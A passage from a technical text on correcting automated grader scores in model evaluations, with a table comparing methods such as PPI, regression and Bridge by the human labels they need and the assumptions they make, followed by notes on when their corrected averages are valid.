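| Predicted human score | An earlier study | The same relationship and a similar mix of true scores |
| Regression by Jain and colleagues | All outputs of at least one model | Each grader has the same error rates for every model |
| PPI and PPI++ | A random sample of each model's outputs | Random sampling |
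| Bridge | From about 20 labels without features, more with them | The assumed equation, and the same coefficients on the new outputs |

All of the methods also need human labels from the intended population of raters.

An evaluation that uses PPI doesn't need a test of identity if it reports only averages or rates and people rate a random sample of every model's outputs. Grader B would fail such a test, but PPI still gives an unbiased average with a valid interval if the sample is large enough. The other corrections can also make a grader that fails the test usable, but if they reuse old labels, someone has to check that the grader's errors haven't changed. Correcting an average doesn't make individual scores accurate, so anyone who acts on single outputs still needs to know how far off the grader is at each score.
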